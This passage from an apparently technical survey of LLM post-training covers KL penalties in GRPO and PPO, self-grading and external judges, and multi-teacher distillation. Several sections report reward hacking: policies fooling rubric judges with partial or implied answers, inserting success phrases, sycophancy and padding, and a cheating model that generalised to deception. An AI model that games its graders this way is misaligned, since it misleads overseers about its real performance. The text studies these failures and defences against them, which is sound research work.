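The opening example shows how much this can matter. The table treats a whole answer as a single choice and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The exploit settles where the push from the reward and the push from the penalty balance:

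| β | Exploit with the correct penalty | Exploit with GRPO's original term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 90% |
| 0.04 | 99.999% | 96% |

Only the correct penalty keeps the exploit rare at β = 0.1. GRPO's term does slightly better at 0.04 because it pushes hard to restore answers that have almost disappeared. The real figures would differ because GRPO applies the term to individual tokens, but a lab that copied β from a PPO recipe into GRPO could have had much less protection than it expected. DeepSeek-V3.2's correction also removes this weakness by restoring the logarithm.

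Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025) tested four ways of applying the penalty, using one model with 7 billion parameters and another with 8 billion. Each way paired one of two estimates, the plain log-ratio or GRPO's D, with one of two places to put it.

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | correct on average, stable | no restraint on average, often unstable |
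| GRPO's D | incorrect, training collapsed | incorrect, stable |

PPO traditionally uses the version at the top left, and GRPO uses the one at the bottom right. If the plain log-ratio is added to the loss, the reference model drops out of the gradient, and the remaining gradient averages to zero and only adds noise. This mistake is easy to miss in code, so a team could make it, see no benefit from "the KL penalty", and remove it.

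Shah and colleagues trained the models on competition mathematics and compared the two stable versions. At β = 0.05, PPO's version beat GRPO's on the Qwen model by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. On the Llama model, GRPO's version beat PPO's by 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Stronger penalties lowered scores with both versions. The science questions test whether learning carries over to subjects outside the training data, but they don't test refusals or honesty.

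The penalty helped more clearly when generation and training ran at the same time. Training on rollouts from old versions of the policy could become unstable without a penalty, and both stable forms of the penalty steadied it. Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference model can close the gap between runs with and without a penalty.

### Whether learning from its own answers keeps a policy close

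The best argument that the penalty is redundant comes from research on forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. Lambert cites their results to support the point that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to its starting model even without a penalty. The closer the policy stayed, the less it forgot of its old abilities. The KL divergence measured on the new task alone accounted for nearly all the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

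The researchers traced the difference to the source of the training answers. A policy that learns from its own answers can only strengthen what it already does, whereas supervised training can pull it towards text it would never have written. The other obvious difference between the methods, punishing wrong answers, had no discernible effect.

Lambert also cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues on navigating from images. They trained models on one set of directions, such as north and east, and tested them on another, such as left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training cut it to 1.3%.

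If on-policy training already keeps forgetting low, a penalty may add little except delay. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that it can do harm. PPO keeps the policy near both the initial model and its own recent state, and as those two move apart, fewer policies satisfy both limits. They replaced the fixed reference with a blend of the two models:

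π_blend ∝ π_0^α · π_t^(1−α)

π_0 is the initial model, π_t the current one, and α sets the mix. On a helpfulness task, judges preferred the result to the initial model's answers in 88% of cases, compared with 81% for standard PPO. He and colleagues conclude that a penalty against a reference model is a choice that depends on the task and can sometimes be left out.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* adds a simple mathematical example in which a KL penalty against the starting model fails to preserve the best answer. The starting model gives that answer at least a sixth of the time, but during training the answer's probability falls almost to zero, even as the average reward rises. A penalty weak enough to allow much improvement counteracts this decline only once the probability is already close to zero.

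The usual KL penalty penalizes new behaviour much more than the loss of old behaviour, which matters for refusals. Always using an exploit that began with a probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of 13.8β. If the reference model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, never refusing it incurs a penalty of only 3.0β. At β = 0.04, that is 0.12 points, which a reward for helpfulness could easily exceed.

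In this theory, resetting the reference model avoids the collapse, and Ackermann and colleagues found that it also worked in practice. On the Reddit summarisation task, with a gold reward model as judge, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62% to 78%. No fixed β did as well, although a weaker fixed penalty has the same optimum in theory. But resets improve learning by no longer tying the model to its original reference.

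### The case for keeping a fixed anchor

On-policy training favours high-reward policies that are close to the starting model. If the reward contains a loophole, the closest high-reward policy may be one that exploits it. Deng and colleagues' model learned from its own answers and still abandoned honest problem-solving after about 50 steps. Results on forgetting measure what a model loses while learning a legitimate task, so they provide little evidence about what it learns from a faulty reward.

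The KL penalty also discourages changes that the reward does not measure, including ones nobody thought to test for, such as a new habit of misleading the user. It does this only when the training prompts bring out the change. Gradient regularisation cannot detect such changes because it does not compare the policy with an earlier model.

The KL penalty's benefit was small or negative when exact rules set the reward, and large when a learned reward model or a judge did. Labs are moving towards the cases where it helped, as they train more on open-ended work that only another model can score and on agent tasks whose checks are incomplete.

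These arguments support a KL penalty that is strong enough to have an effect, correctly calculated, and applied to prompts that include dangerous requests. They give much less support to a penalty with β = 0.001 on mathematics problems. A lab that removes such a weak penalty probably gives up little protection against exploits, because the penalty provided little. A lab loses more protection if it uses the same setting for general requests scored by a judge.

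### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a large model with and without a KL penalty and then measures refusals, honesty and reward hacking. Cho and colleagues measured harmful answers but did not vary the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues varied it, but they measured accuracy and win rates on models of up to 3 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also varied it and measured task success on agents of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

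Such an experiment would start several runs from the same safety-trained assistant and train them on the mixture labs now use, with verifiers for some prompts and a judge for others. It would need at least three penalty settings, such as β = 0, 0.001 and 0.1, with the corrected estimate. Comparing the policies both at equal reward and after equal training would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of learning less. The tests would have to include planted loopholes and dangerous requests that never appear in training, scored by evaluators that supply no reward. Repeating each run would also matter, since a single collapse can dominate a comparison.

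The cost would be considerable for a university but modest for a leading lab. R1-Zero's training cost about $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, so comparing two settings with runs of that size would cost roughly $400,000, and comparing three would cost roughly $600,000, before any repeats. A lab that has already trained with and without the penalty, as TMax's developers did, would only need to run safety tests on the models it saved.

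## From separate reward models to models that grade themselves

The KL penalty helps most when a model, rather than a rule, scores the answers, so the choice of scoring model is important. InstructGPT and Llama 2-Chat learned from separate, frozen reward models. Labs have since tried scoring answers with rules, language models that apply written criteria, and the policy itself.

| Model | Scorer for reasoning problems | Scorer for open-ended requests | Does that second scorer change during training? |
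|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | rules | two trained reward models | no |
| Kimi K2 | mainly rules and tests | K2 itself, comparing answers against rubrics | yes |
| GLM-5 | judge models and automatic tests | rules, trained reward models and generative reward models | not stated |
| DeepSeek-V4 | rules and tests | the policy itself, guided by rubrics | yes |

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules for reasoning

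DeepSeek used rules to check R1's final answers to mathematics problems, which had to be in a fixed format, and tested its code by running it on test cases. It gave equal weight to a second reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using neural reward models on these problems. Policies tend to exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes substantial compute and complicates the process. Retraining reduces this exploitation, so a lab that skips the repeated retraining Meta did for Llama 2 must accept more reward hacking. By the byte counts in the background section, a reward model of R1's size needs 1.3 TB when frozen and 10.7 TB in training. In this case, rules were less prone to reward hacking and also needed almost no memory and no retraining.

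No rule could score general requests, so DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. To label the helpfulness data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe, and used it to score the policy's reasoning as well as its final answer. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, so the helpfulness labels already came from a model closely related to the policy.

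DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking. With the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, got worse.

A policy can still exploit a rule-based reward, even though flattery doesn't work on it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the training score was about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The team suspected that a length limit was cutting answers short and doubled the limit, but the collapse happened again because the reward formula was at fault.

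Learning to cheat on tests may also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat in programming environments from Anthropic's own production training also behaved deceptively in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

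### Rubrics in Kimi K2 and mixed rewards in GLM-5

Moonshot AI extended Kimi K2's reinforcement learning to creative writing and open-ended questions by having K2 judge its own answers. K2 wrote several answers to a prompt, then compared them in pairs against rubrics (written lists of criteria). Moonshot calls the judging role a critic, but K2's judgements supply the reward that a critic in PPO would only predict.

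As a precaution, Moonshot kept training the judge on K2's latest answers to problems that a verifier could check, hoping that this would also improve its judgement of other answers. It also wrote rules against two tricks: opening with a compliment to the user and explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot acknowledged that the rules also discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong", so K2 may sometimes sound more certain than it should. A verifier for mathematics problems would not correct this.

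For general requests, Zhipu combined three kinds of scorer, and *GLM-5* names a weakness of each. Rules are precise but cover only what a deterministic rule can express. Trained reward models are efficient and consistent, but policies can exploit superficial patterns in their scores. Generative reward models, which write out a judgement, resist this better but give more variable scores. *GLM-5* gives no measurements to support these comparisons.

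Averaging would reduce the variability of a generative reward model's judgements, but not any bias they share. The mean of four independent judgements of the same answer varies half as much as a single judgement but takes four times as much generation.

Zhipu also added answers written by human experts as examples of good style. It had noticed that models trained only on model-written answers tend to become verbose and formulaic.

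### How DeepSeek-V4's policy became its own judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that DeepSeek no longer uses reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek prepared training data with rubrics and used a generative reward model to evaluate the policy's answers. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge answers as well as produce them. DeepSeek used this method for the specialist models that it later combined into one.

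DeepSeek gives two reasons for having a model grade itself. The model can apply its reasoning ability to the evaluation, which DeepSeek says results in "highly robust scoring", and the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. DeepSeek does not mention memory as a reason. Its description does not compare the method with using a separate judge or explain how the annotations correct the model's judgements.

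A separate frozen judge as large as the biggest V4 model (1.6 trillion parameters) would need 3.2 TB, about 11% of the combined memory for the judge and a policy in training. A reference model takes the same share. Computation probably increased, because a conventional reward model scores an answer in one forward pass, while a generative one writes its judgement token by token. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) trained a Norwegian model with a language model as judge and used most of the hardware for the judge. Comparing answers in pairs can take even more computation, because eight answers form 28 pairs. The clearest saving is therefore in human labour.

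OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a method for training its reasoning models to follow safety rules, uses a separate judge model to score the policy's answers against the relevant part of the written safety specification. During reinforcement learning, the judge does not see the policy's reasoning, so the policy has less incentive to write reasoning that merely looks good to the judge. The policy can still learn to exploit the judge, which is also a language model, but updating the policy does not change the judge.

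### Errors that a judge shares with the policy

A separate judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%.

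Suppose a policy answers 200 questions wrongly. A judge answers each question itself and approves the policy's answer if the two match.

| Judge | Questions it also gets wrong | Chance of the same wrong answer | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, with unrelated errors | 100 | 33% | 33 |
| Separate, with typical overlap | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Close relative of the policy | 100 | 97% | 97 |
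| Stronger close relative | 40 | 97% | 39 |

The first three judges are equally accurate on these questions, yet the close relative approves almost three times as many wrong answers as the judge with unrelated errors. Reinforcement learning then makes the approved mistakes more common. The last row supports using a strong model to judge itself or its relatives. That judge shares nearly all its errors with the policy, but makes so few that it approves fewer wrong answers than a weaker judge with typical overlap.

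Using a judge from another company only partly solves the problem. Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but also between more accurate models in general. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

Adding more judges also helps less than one might expect. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

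n_eff = n / ( 1 + (n − 1) · ρ )

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

Many studies report that models overrate their own answers, but a judge may also score its own answers higher because they are better. If a judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 on average and another model's answers 7, while people give the same answers 7.5 and 7, only half of the one-point gap is bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparisons without human ratings can find self-preference where none exists. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures how far a judge's scores for its own answers exceed trusted scores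 for the same answers.

The size of self-preference bias varies widely. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, *UDA* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above those of other judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested on image tasks, and signs that Qwen models favoured each other. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little or none when models judged short answers taken from a passage. Such answers probably leave little room for a preference in style.

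A judge's constant preference for the policy's own answers would not affect GRPO training. All the answers in a group come from the policy, so adding half a point to each raises the group average by half a point and leaves every advantage unchanged. The judge's preferences affect training only when it favours some of the policy's answers over others. If it favours the policy's most familiar style, for example, training will make that style more common. Comparing the policy's answers with other models' answers does not measure this effect.

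### When the scorer changes with the policy

If the policy is also the judge, its average score may rise because its answers improved or because its judging became more lenient. To compare scores from different points in training, a lab must therefore have a fixed judge rescore the old answers.

The same weights produce the answers and the judgements, so learning to write differently can also change how the model judges. GRPO does not directly reward leniency, because it treats each score as a fixed number when it updates the policy. DeepSeek-V4's training of the judging role could correct changes in how the model judges if the human annotations are good enough, but DeepSeek has not published measurements showing whether it does.

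*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a self-driving study, compared judges inside the training loop with a sealed judge that training never used. After one round, the gap between the in-loop judge and the sealed judge was 0.095 when the in-loop judge had learned from its own labels and 0.045 when it had learned from true labels. The sealed judge rejected all 15 proposed updates. The judge that learned from its own labels accepted one update in each repetition of the experiment, and every update it accepted made the policy drive worse in an unfamiliar city.

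Some methods use no judge and reward whichever answer the policy gives most often. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, and a policy answers 12 in 40% of its attempts, 15 in 35% and 9 in 25%. In a large group of attempts, 12 will usually win the vote and earn the reward, so its share grows. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under such a reward, the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) adds that raising the temperature to sample more varied answers changes how fast this happens but does not prevent it.

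A model that grades its own answers against a rubric can do better than a majority vote, because rereading an answer may reveal a mistake. How often this happens depends on the model and the task.

A lab could also use a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses this design as a baseline, adapting an earlier method in which the policy scored its own answers to produce preference data. The frozen copy shares the policy's original errors, but it does not change during training. A lab that already keeps a reference model for a KL penalty could also use it as the judge, without loading another model.

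### How policies exploit separate judges

Even a separate, frozen judge can reward worse answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happened when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model at Scale AI on medical and science questions. For each criterion k in a rubric, the judge decided whether the answer met it (g_k = 1) or not (g_k = 0), and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

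R = Σ w_k · g_k / Σ w_k

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third earns 0.7. A judge that wrongly credits the second criterion raises the reward to 1.

The researchers used either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic applied the same rubrics but never supplied the reward. Every 25 updates, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

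| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how reliable its rewards will be later, because the policy learns to produce answers the judge misjudges. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on more than four in five medical criteria before training, but by the end most of the improvement in its medical scores was false. Medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

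On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues note that GPT-OSS-120B is substantially more expensive to run, which is partly why weaker judges remain common. A tight compute budget can thus directly make training less safe.

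Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found a similar gap. In one setting, the share of held-out answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% with no detectable gain in accuracy. With weaker judges, accuracy fell, in one case from about 33% to 2%.

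Policies can also learn to praise their own output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training models to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent's actions. The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully", which raised the judge's score without making the prediction more accurate. The developers therefore based part of the reward on a rule-based verifier that such phrases could not influence. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy and padding as other common exploits.

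### Where self-grading has worked

Some experiments support DeepSeek's choice by showing that replacing a separate judge with the policy doesn't always make the result much worse. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy performed almost as well on four open-ended benchmarks when it judged itself as when much larger models judged it.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that after about 100 training steps, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy's safety verdicts on its own text agreed with those of a strong external judge about 89% of the time. When the policy used its own verdicts to choose the best of eight answers, 98.2% of its choices were safe, compared with 99.4% when a model 86 times larger chose. Self-judging takes less compute and memory here because users need only the small model. But the external judge is also a model, so any errors it shares with the policy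 would not show up in these figures.

Self-judging carries less risk when a verifier has already checked the most important property. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the policy judged which of two attempts at a programming task showed better debugging and editing, but only if both had passed all the tests. Every ten training steps, the researchers also had Kimi K2.5 judge 200 of the same pairs. The F1 score for agreement between the two judges (1 is perfect) stayed around 0.6 to 0.7 and fell somewhat in the later stages of training, while the trained models kept improving.

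A judge that reasons before scoring may also be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking with judges that did not reason. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policy's scores also rose under the trusted judge, GPT-OSS-120B, but progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly accelerated. The policy may have learned to write better answers or found a style that both judges score highly. Another language model's score cannot show which happened, so people would need to read the answers.

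### Held-out evaluators in practice

All three labs report at least one evaluation that they did not use as a training reward. DeepSeek's comparison of R1's helpfulness reward with its Codeforces results comes closest to the experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, because it tracked both scores during training. But Codeforces tests programming, so the comparison would not have revealed a loss of honesty. DeepSeek also tested the finished R1 on six public safety benchmarks and against jailbreaks, and judged its built-in safety moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

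A benchmark can resemble the training reward even when it uses a different judge. R1's final training stage raised its Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. But DeepSeek-V3 had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to label the preference pairs for the helpfulness reward model, so R1 had been trained on a standard close to the benchmark's.

Moonshot tested Kimi K2 on a held-out set of Chinese user requests and restricted access to the set so that developers could not tune the model to it. K2 beat a version of ChatGPT on 65.4% of the requests and lost on 17.0%. Zhipu reported that GLM-5 ranked first among open models on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). These tests measure whether the finished model is useful or popular. In describing their reward designs, none of the labs reports using a separate judge to track refusals or honesty during training and comparing the results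 with the reward.

Such a check need not be large. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts per subject. They also tested a cheaper warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

Δ = average per token of [ log π(y|x) − log π(y|x, rubric) ]

The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

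Neither the panel nor this warning sign can detect a fault in the rubric. Even with the stronger training judge, models that applied the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while models asked for an overall judgement without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. A held-out evaluator therefore needs separate criteria as well as separate weights, and a small set of human judgements can help check whether those criteria are right.

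## Distillation from several teacher models

Several labs added large frozen models to a later stage of training while they were removing critics, reference models and separate judges from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on several domains in a single mixed run. For the successor, it trained a separate specialist in each domain, using supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merged the specialists into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the merging method, on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained (the student) writes answers and frozen teacher models supply the probabilities it should have given to each token. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers.

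The student writes the answers because a model that only imitates its teachers' text never learns how to continue after its own mistakes. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to older work on imitation learning, in which an expert corrects a learner in the situations the learner's own actions lead to. They credit Thinking Machines Lab with showing in 2025 that the method works for training language models to reason.

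### The loss for one token

At each position in the student's answer, the loss is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher:

KL(π ‖ π_T) = Σ π(v) · log[ π(v) / π_T(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and π(v) and π_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to v as the next token. With several teachers, DeepSeek multiplies each teacher's term by a weight and adds the results. In practice, a mathematics problem uses the mathematics teacher and a programming task uses the coding teacher.

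Suppose the student has written "The capital of Australia is" and only three continuations are possible. The divergence is then 0.61. The fourth column of the table shows how training changes the score used to compute each probability, before that change is multiplied by the learning rate.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Exact update | Update if student wrote "Canberra" | If "Sydney" | If "Melbourne" |
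|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.60 | +0.29 | +1.04 | +0.35 |
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.59 | −0.24 | −1.25 | +0.28 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.62 |

The last three columns show a version of the method that needs fewer computing resources and uses only the token the student wrote. It takes log( π_T/π ) for that token as the advantage in an ordinary reinforcement learning update. The advantage is +0.59 for "Canberra", −2.08 for "Sydney" and −0.69 for "Melbourne". Averaged over what the student writes, these updates equal the exact one, but a single update is an unreliable estimate of it. For example, when the student writes "Melbourne", the update makes "Sydney" more likely, even though the teacher gives "Sydney" a probability of only 5%.

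DeepSeek acknowledged that the single-token version uses fewer resources, but rejected it because its noisy updates often made training unstable. Using the full distribution required storing much more data.

### Fitting the teachers into memory

By the byte counts in the background section, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model needs 25.6 TB during training, and ten frozen teachers of the same size would need another 32 TB. DeepSeek therefore keeps the teachers' weights in shared storage and loads each teacher only when it has answers to process, splitting the weights across machines. It also compresses most of each teacher's weights to 4 bits.

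Storing the teachers' outputs is a second problem. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, the scores for a single million-token sequence would take at least 400 GB at four bytes each. DeepSeek stores only the teacher's last internal state at each position and recalculates the scores during training by passing those states through the teacher's output layer, or head. It sorts the training examples by teacher, so each head loads once per small batch and at most one is in GPU memory at a time. Heads load in the background while the GPUs calculate.

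Upstage, a South Korean company, solved the same problems for a 250-billion-parameter model with twelve teachers, and published more of the numbers. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), full teacher distributions would have taken about 26 GB for each small batch. Upstage instead used the teachers' internal states, which are 48 times smaller. The student rebuilds the scores from them for 1,024 tokens at a time, which keeps peak memory at about 1.1 GB. Only one teacher is loaded on the GPUs at a time, while copies of all twelve are kept in ordinary memory. Upstage ran the teachers on separate machines so that training would not have to wait for them, and accepted the cost of the extra hardware.

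Each answer goes to only one teacher, so the teachers' total computation depends on the number of answers, not the number of teachers. If a lab can manage more than ten frozen models at this scale, the memory for a single reference model is unlikely to have been a serious obstacle.

### GLM-5's earlier checkpoints and Kimi K3's nine teachers

Zhipu trained GLM-5 first on reasoning, then on agent tasks and then on general requests. Training for one goal after another can gradually erode what a model learned before, so Zhipu used distillation in the last stage to recover lost skills. According to *GLM-5*, the teachers are saved versions of the model from the end of earlier stages, including supervised fine-tuning, reasoning and general training. The student answers prompts from each teacher's training set.

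Zhipu left the KL penalty out of the reasoning stage, but distillation brings back an earlier version of the model as an anchor. A penalty is meant to keep the model from losing earlier behaviour during training. Distillation is meant to restore that behaviour afterwards, and it restores only what the chosen prompts bring out. Each teacher also takes up as much memory as the reference model that Zhipu avoided by leaving out the penalty.

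According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter analysis, Moonshot AI used nine teachers for Kimi K3, one for each combination of task type (general, agentic or coding) and reasoning effort (three levels). DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models for different amounts of reasoning.

GLM-5 and Kimi K3 both use the single-token version that DeepSeek rejected. According to the newsletter ArXivIQ's summary of the Kimi report, Moonshot also caps the size of each token's advantage to limit the noise. If the cap were 2, the −2.08 for "Sydney" would become −2, and a token with almost no probability under the teacher would also get −2. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a third model trained this way, using seven specialists. The model's developers had software for full distributions but chose not to use it, though they corrected for differences between the generation and training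 programs. The single-token method evidently works at scale with such precautions, but none of these reports establishes how much quality it loses.

### What distillation saves

Distillation gets its training signal from the teacher, so it does not need GRPO's group of answers to each prompt. Zhipu set the group size to 1 and trained on batches of 1,024 answers. Motif 3's developers and Upstage also used one answer per prompt.

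By the operation counts in the background section, generating one answer, scoring it with a teacher and training on it takes about 12PT operations, where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens in the answer. GRPO with sixteen answers per prompt, a verifier and no reference model takes about 160PT, so distillation needs about one-thirteenth of the computation per prompt. Distillation also gives feedback on every token, while a verifier usually gives one number for the whole answer.

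These per-prompt figures leave out the compute used to train the specialist teachers. DeepSeek and Upstage first trained every teacher with reinforcement learning, so distillation replaced only the mixed run that would otherwise have combined the skills. Whether the whole process uses less compute depends on how much training the specialists needed.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) compared distillation from four specialists with mixed reinforcement learning in a small test, using a 4-billion-parameter model and four reasoning tasks. Distillation quickly approached the specialists' average score and then stopped improving. Mixed reinforcement learning improved more slowly but ended at 47.7, about three points above that average. A hybrid that kept the verifiers' rewards and strengthened the part of each update that pointed towards the teacher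 reached 58.8. Pure distillation thus appears to match the teachers quickly but to be poorly suited to surpassing them. Upstage openly accepted that limit because it aimed to match twelve strong specialists.

Averaging the specialists' weights takes even less compute, because no model has to generate answers. DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the performance loss common with weight merging and mixed reinforcement learning, but it gives no measurements in its account of the method. Other results are mixed. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports that merging multimodal specialists closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the teachers before any distillation. It also cites two studies. In one, merging recovered most of the gains, and well-tuned distillation on fixed data matched on-policy distillation. In the other, on-policy distillation beat averaging for video specialists.

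### The reward contained in a teacher

Upstage gives a second reason for leaving verifiers out of the merging stage, which is that the student then has no reward to hack. The specialists had already learned from verifiers, so their reward is "already implicit in its distribution", as the report puts it for each teacher. A short identity shows what this means. For any earlier model π_ref,

−KL( π ‖ π_T ) = E[ log( π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] − KL( π ‖ π_ref )

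The right-hand side is the PPO objective with β = 1 and a new reward, log( π_T/π_ref ). This reward is positive for any behavior that reinforcement learning made more common in the teacher, including exploits. Suppose a coding specialist has learned to cheat on a certain kind of test in 60% of its answers, and the model it started from did so once in a million. Even if no test is run during distillation, cheating then carries an implicit reward of 13.3, and a student that matches the teacher perfectly also cheats 60% of the time.

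Updating the student cannot change how a frozen teacher scores it, but those scores are only as good as the reward used to train the teacher. Some of DeepSeek's specialists learned hard-to-verify tasks from rewards they had assigned to themselves. Because the specialists are separate models, developers can check each one for exploits before merging, which would be easier than finding the exploits afterwards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions this benefit in general terms, noting that its developers could evaluate each expert independently before combining them.

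### Which teacher carries refusals and honesty

Distillation keeps the student close to specialist teachers that have moved away from the earlier model, whereas an ordinary KL penalty keeps it close to the earlier model itself. The student's refusals therefore depend on which teacher handles dangerous requests.

| Model | Teachers | Signal for each token | Likeliest source of refusals or honesty |
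|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | more than ten | full distribution | unclear; the examples given are mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following |
| GLM-5 | its own earlier checkpoints | written token | the checkpoint from general training |
| Kimi K3 | nine | written token, capped | the three general teachers |
| Solar Open 2 | twelve | full distribution | specialists in safety and in abstention |
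| Beam | two | full distribution | an expert in helpfulness, safety and conversation |

GLM-5's general training aimed at correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks, but not at refusing dangerous requests. Correctness covers factual errors and invented knowledge, so the checkpoint from that training could restore some honesty. Six of Kimi K3's nine teachers specialised in agentic or coding tasks. If those six already made the unexpected decisions that Moonshot warned about in the finished model, distillation would have passed on that behaviour.

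One of the specialist models that Upstage merged into Solar Open 2 learned safety, and another learned abstention, which here presumably means declining to answer when the model does not know. In a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation, evaluators preferred Solar Open 2 in 44.1% of cases and the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model in 26.6%. Solar Open 2 led by the most on alignment, honesty and safety. However, Upstage attributes this to the model's knowledge of Korean norms, and the comparison does not show how much of the safety specialist's behaviour survived the merging.

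Even a good safety teacher affects only the answers that reach it. A request to write malware looks like a programming task, and a system that sorts prompts by subject may send it to the coding specialist. Suppose the safety specialist refuses such requests 99% of the time and the coding specialist 60%. If every such request goes to the coding teacher, the student's target is 60%. If the lab divides them between the two, the best student multiplies the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power of its share:

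π*(y|x) ∝ π_safety(y|x)^w · π_coding(y|x)^(1−w)

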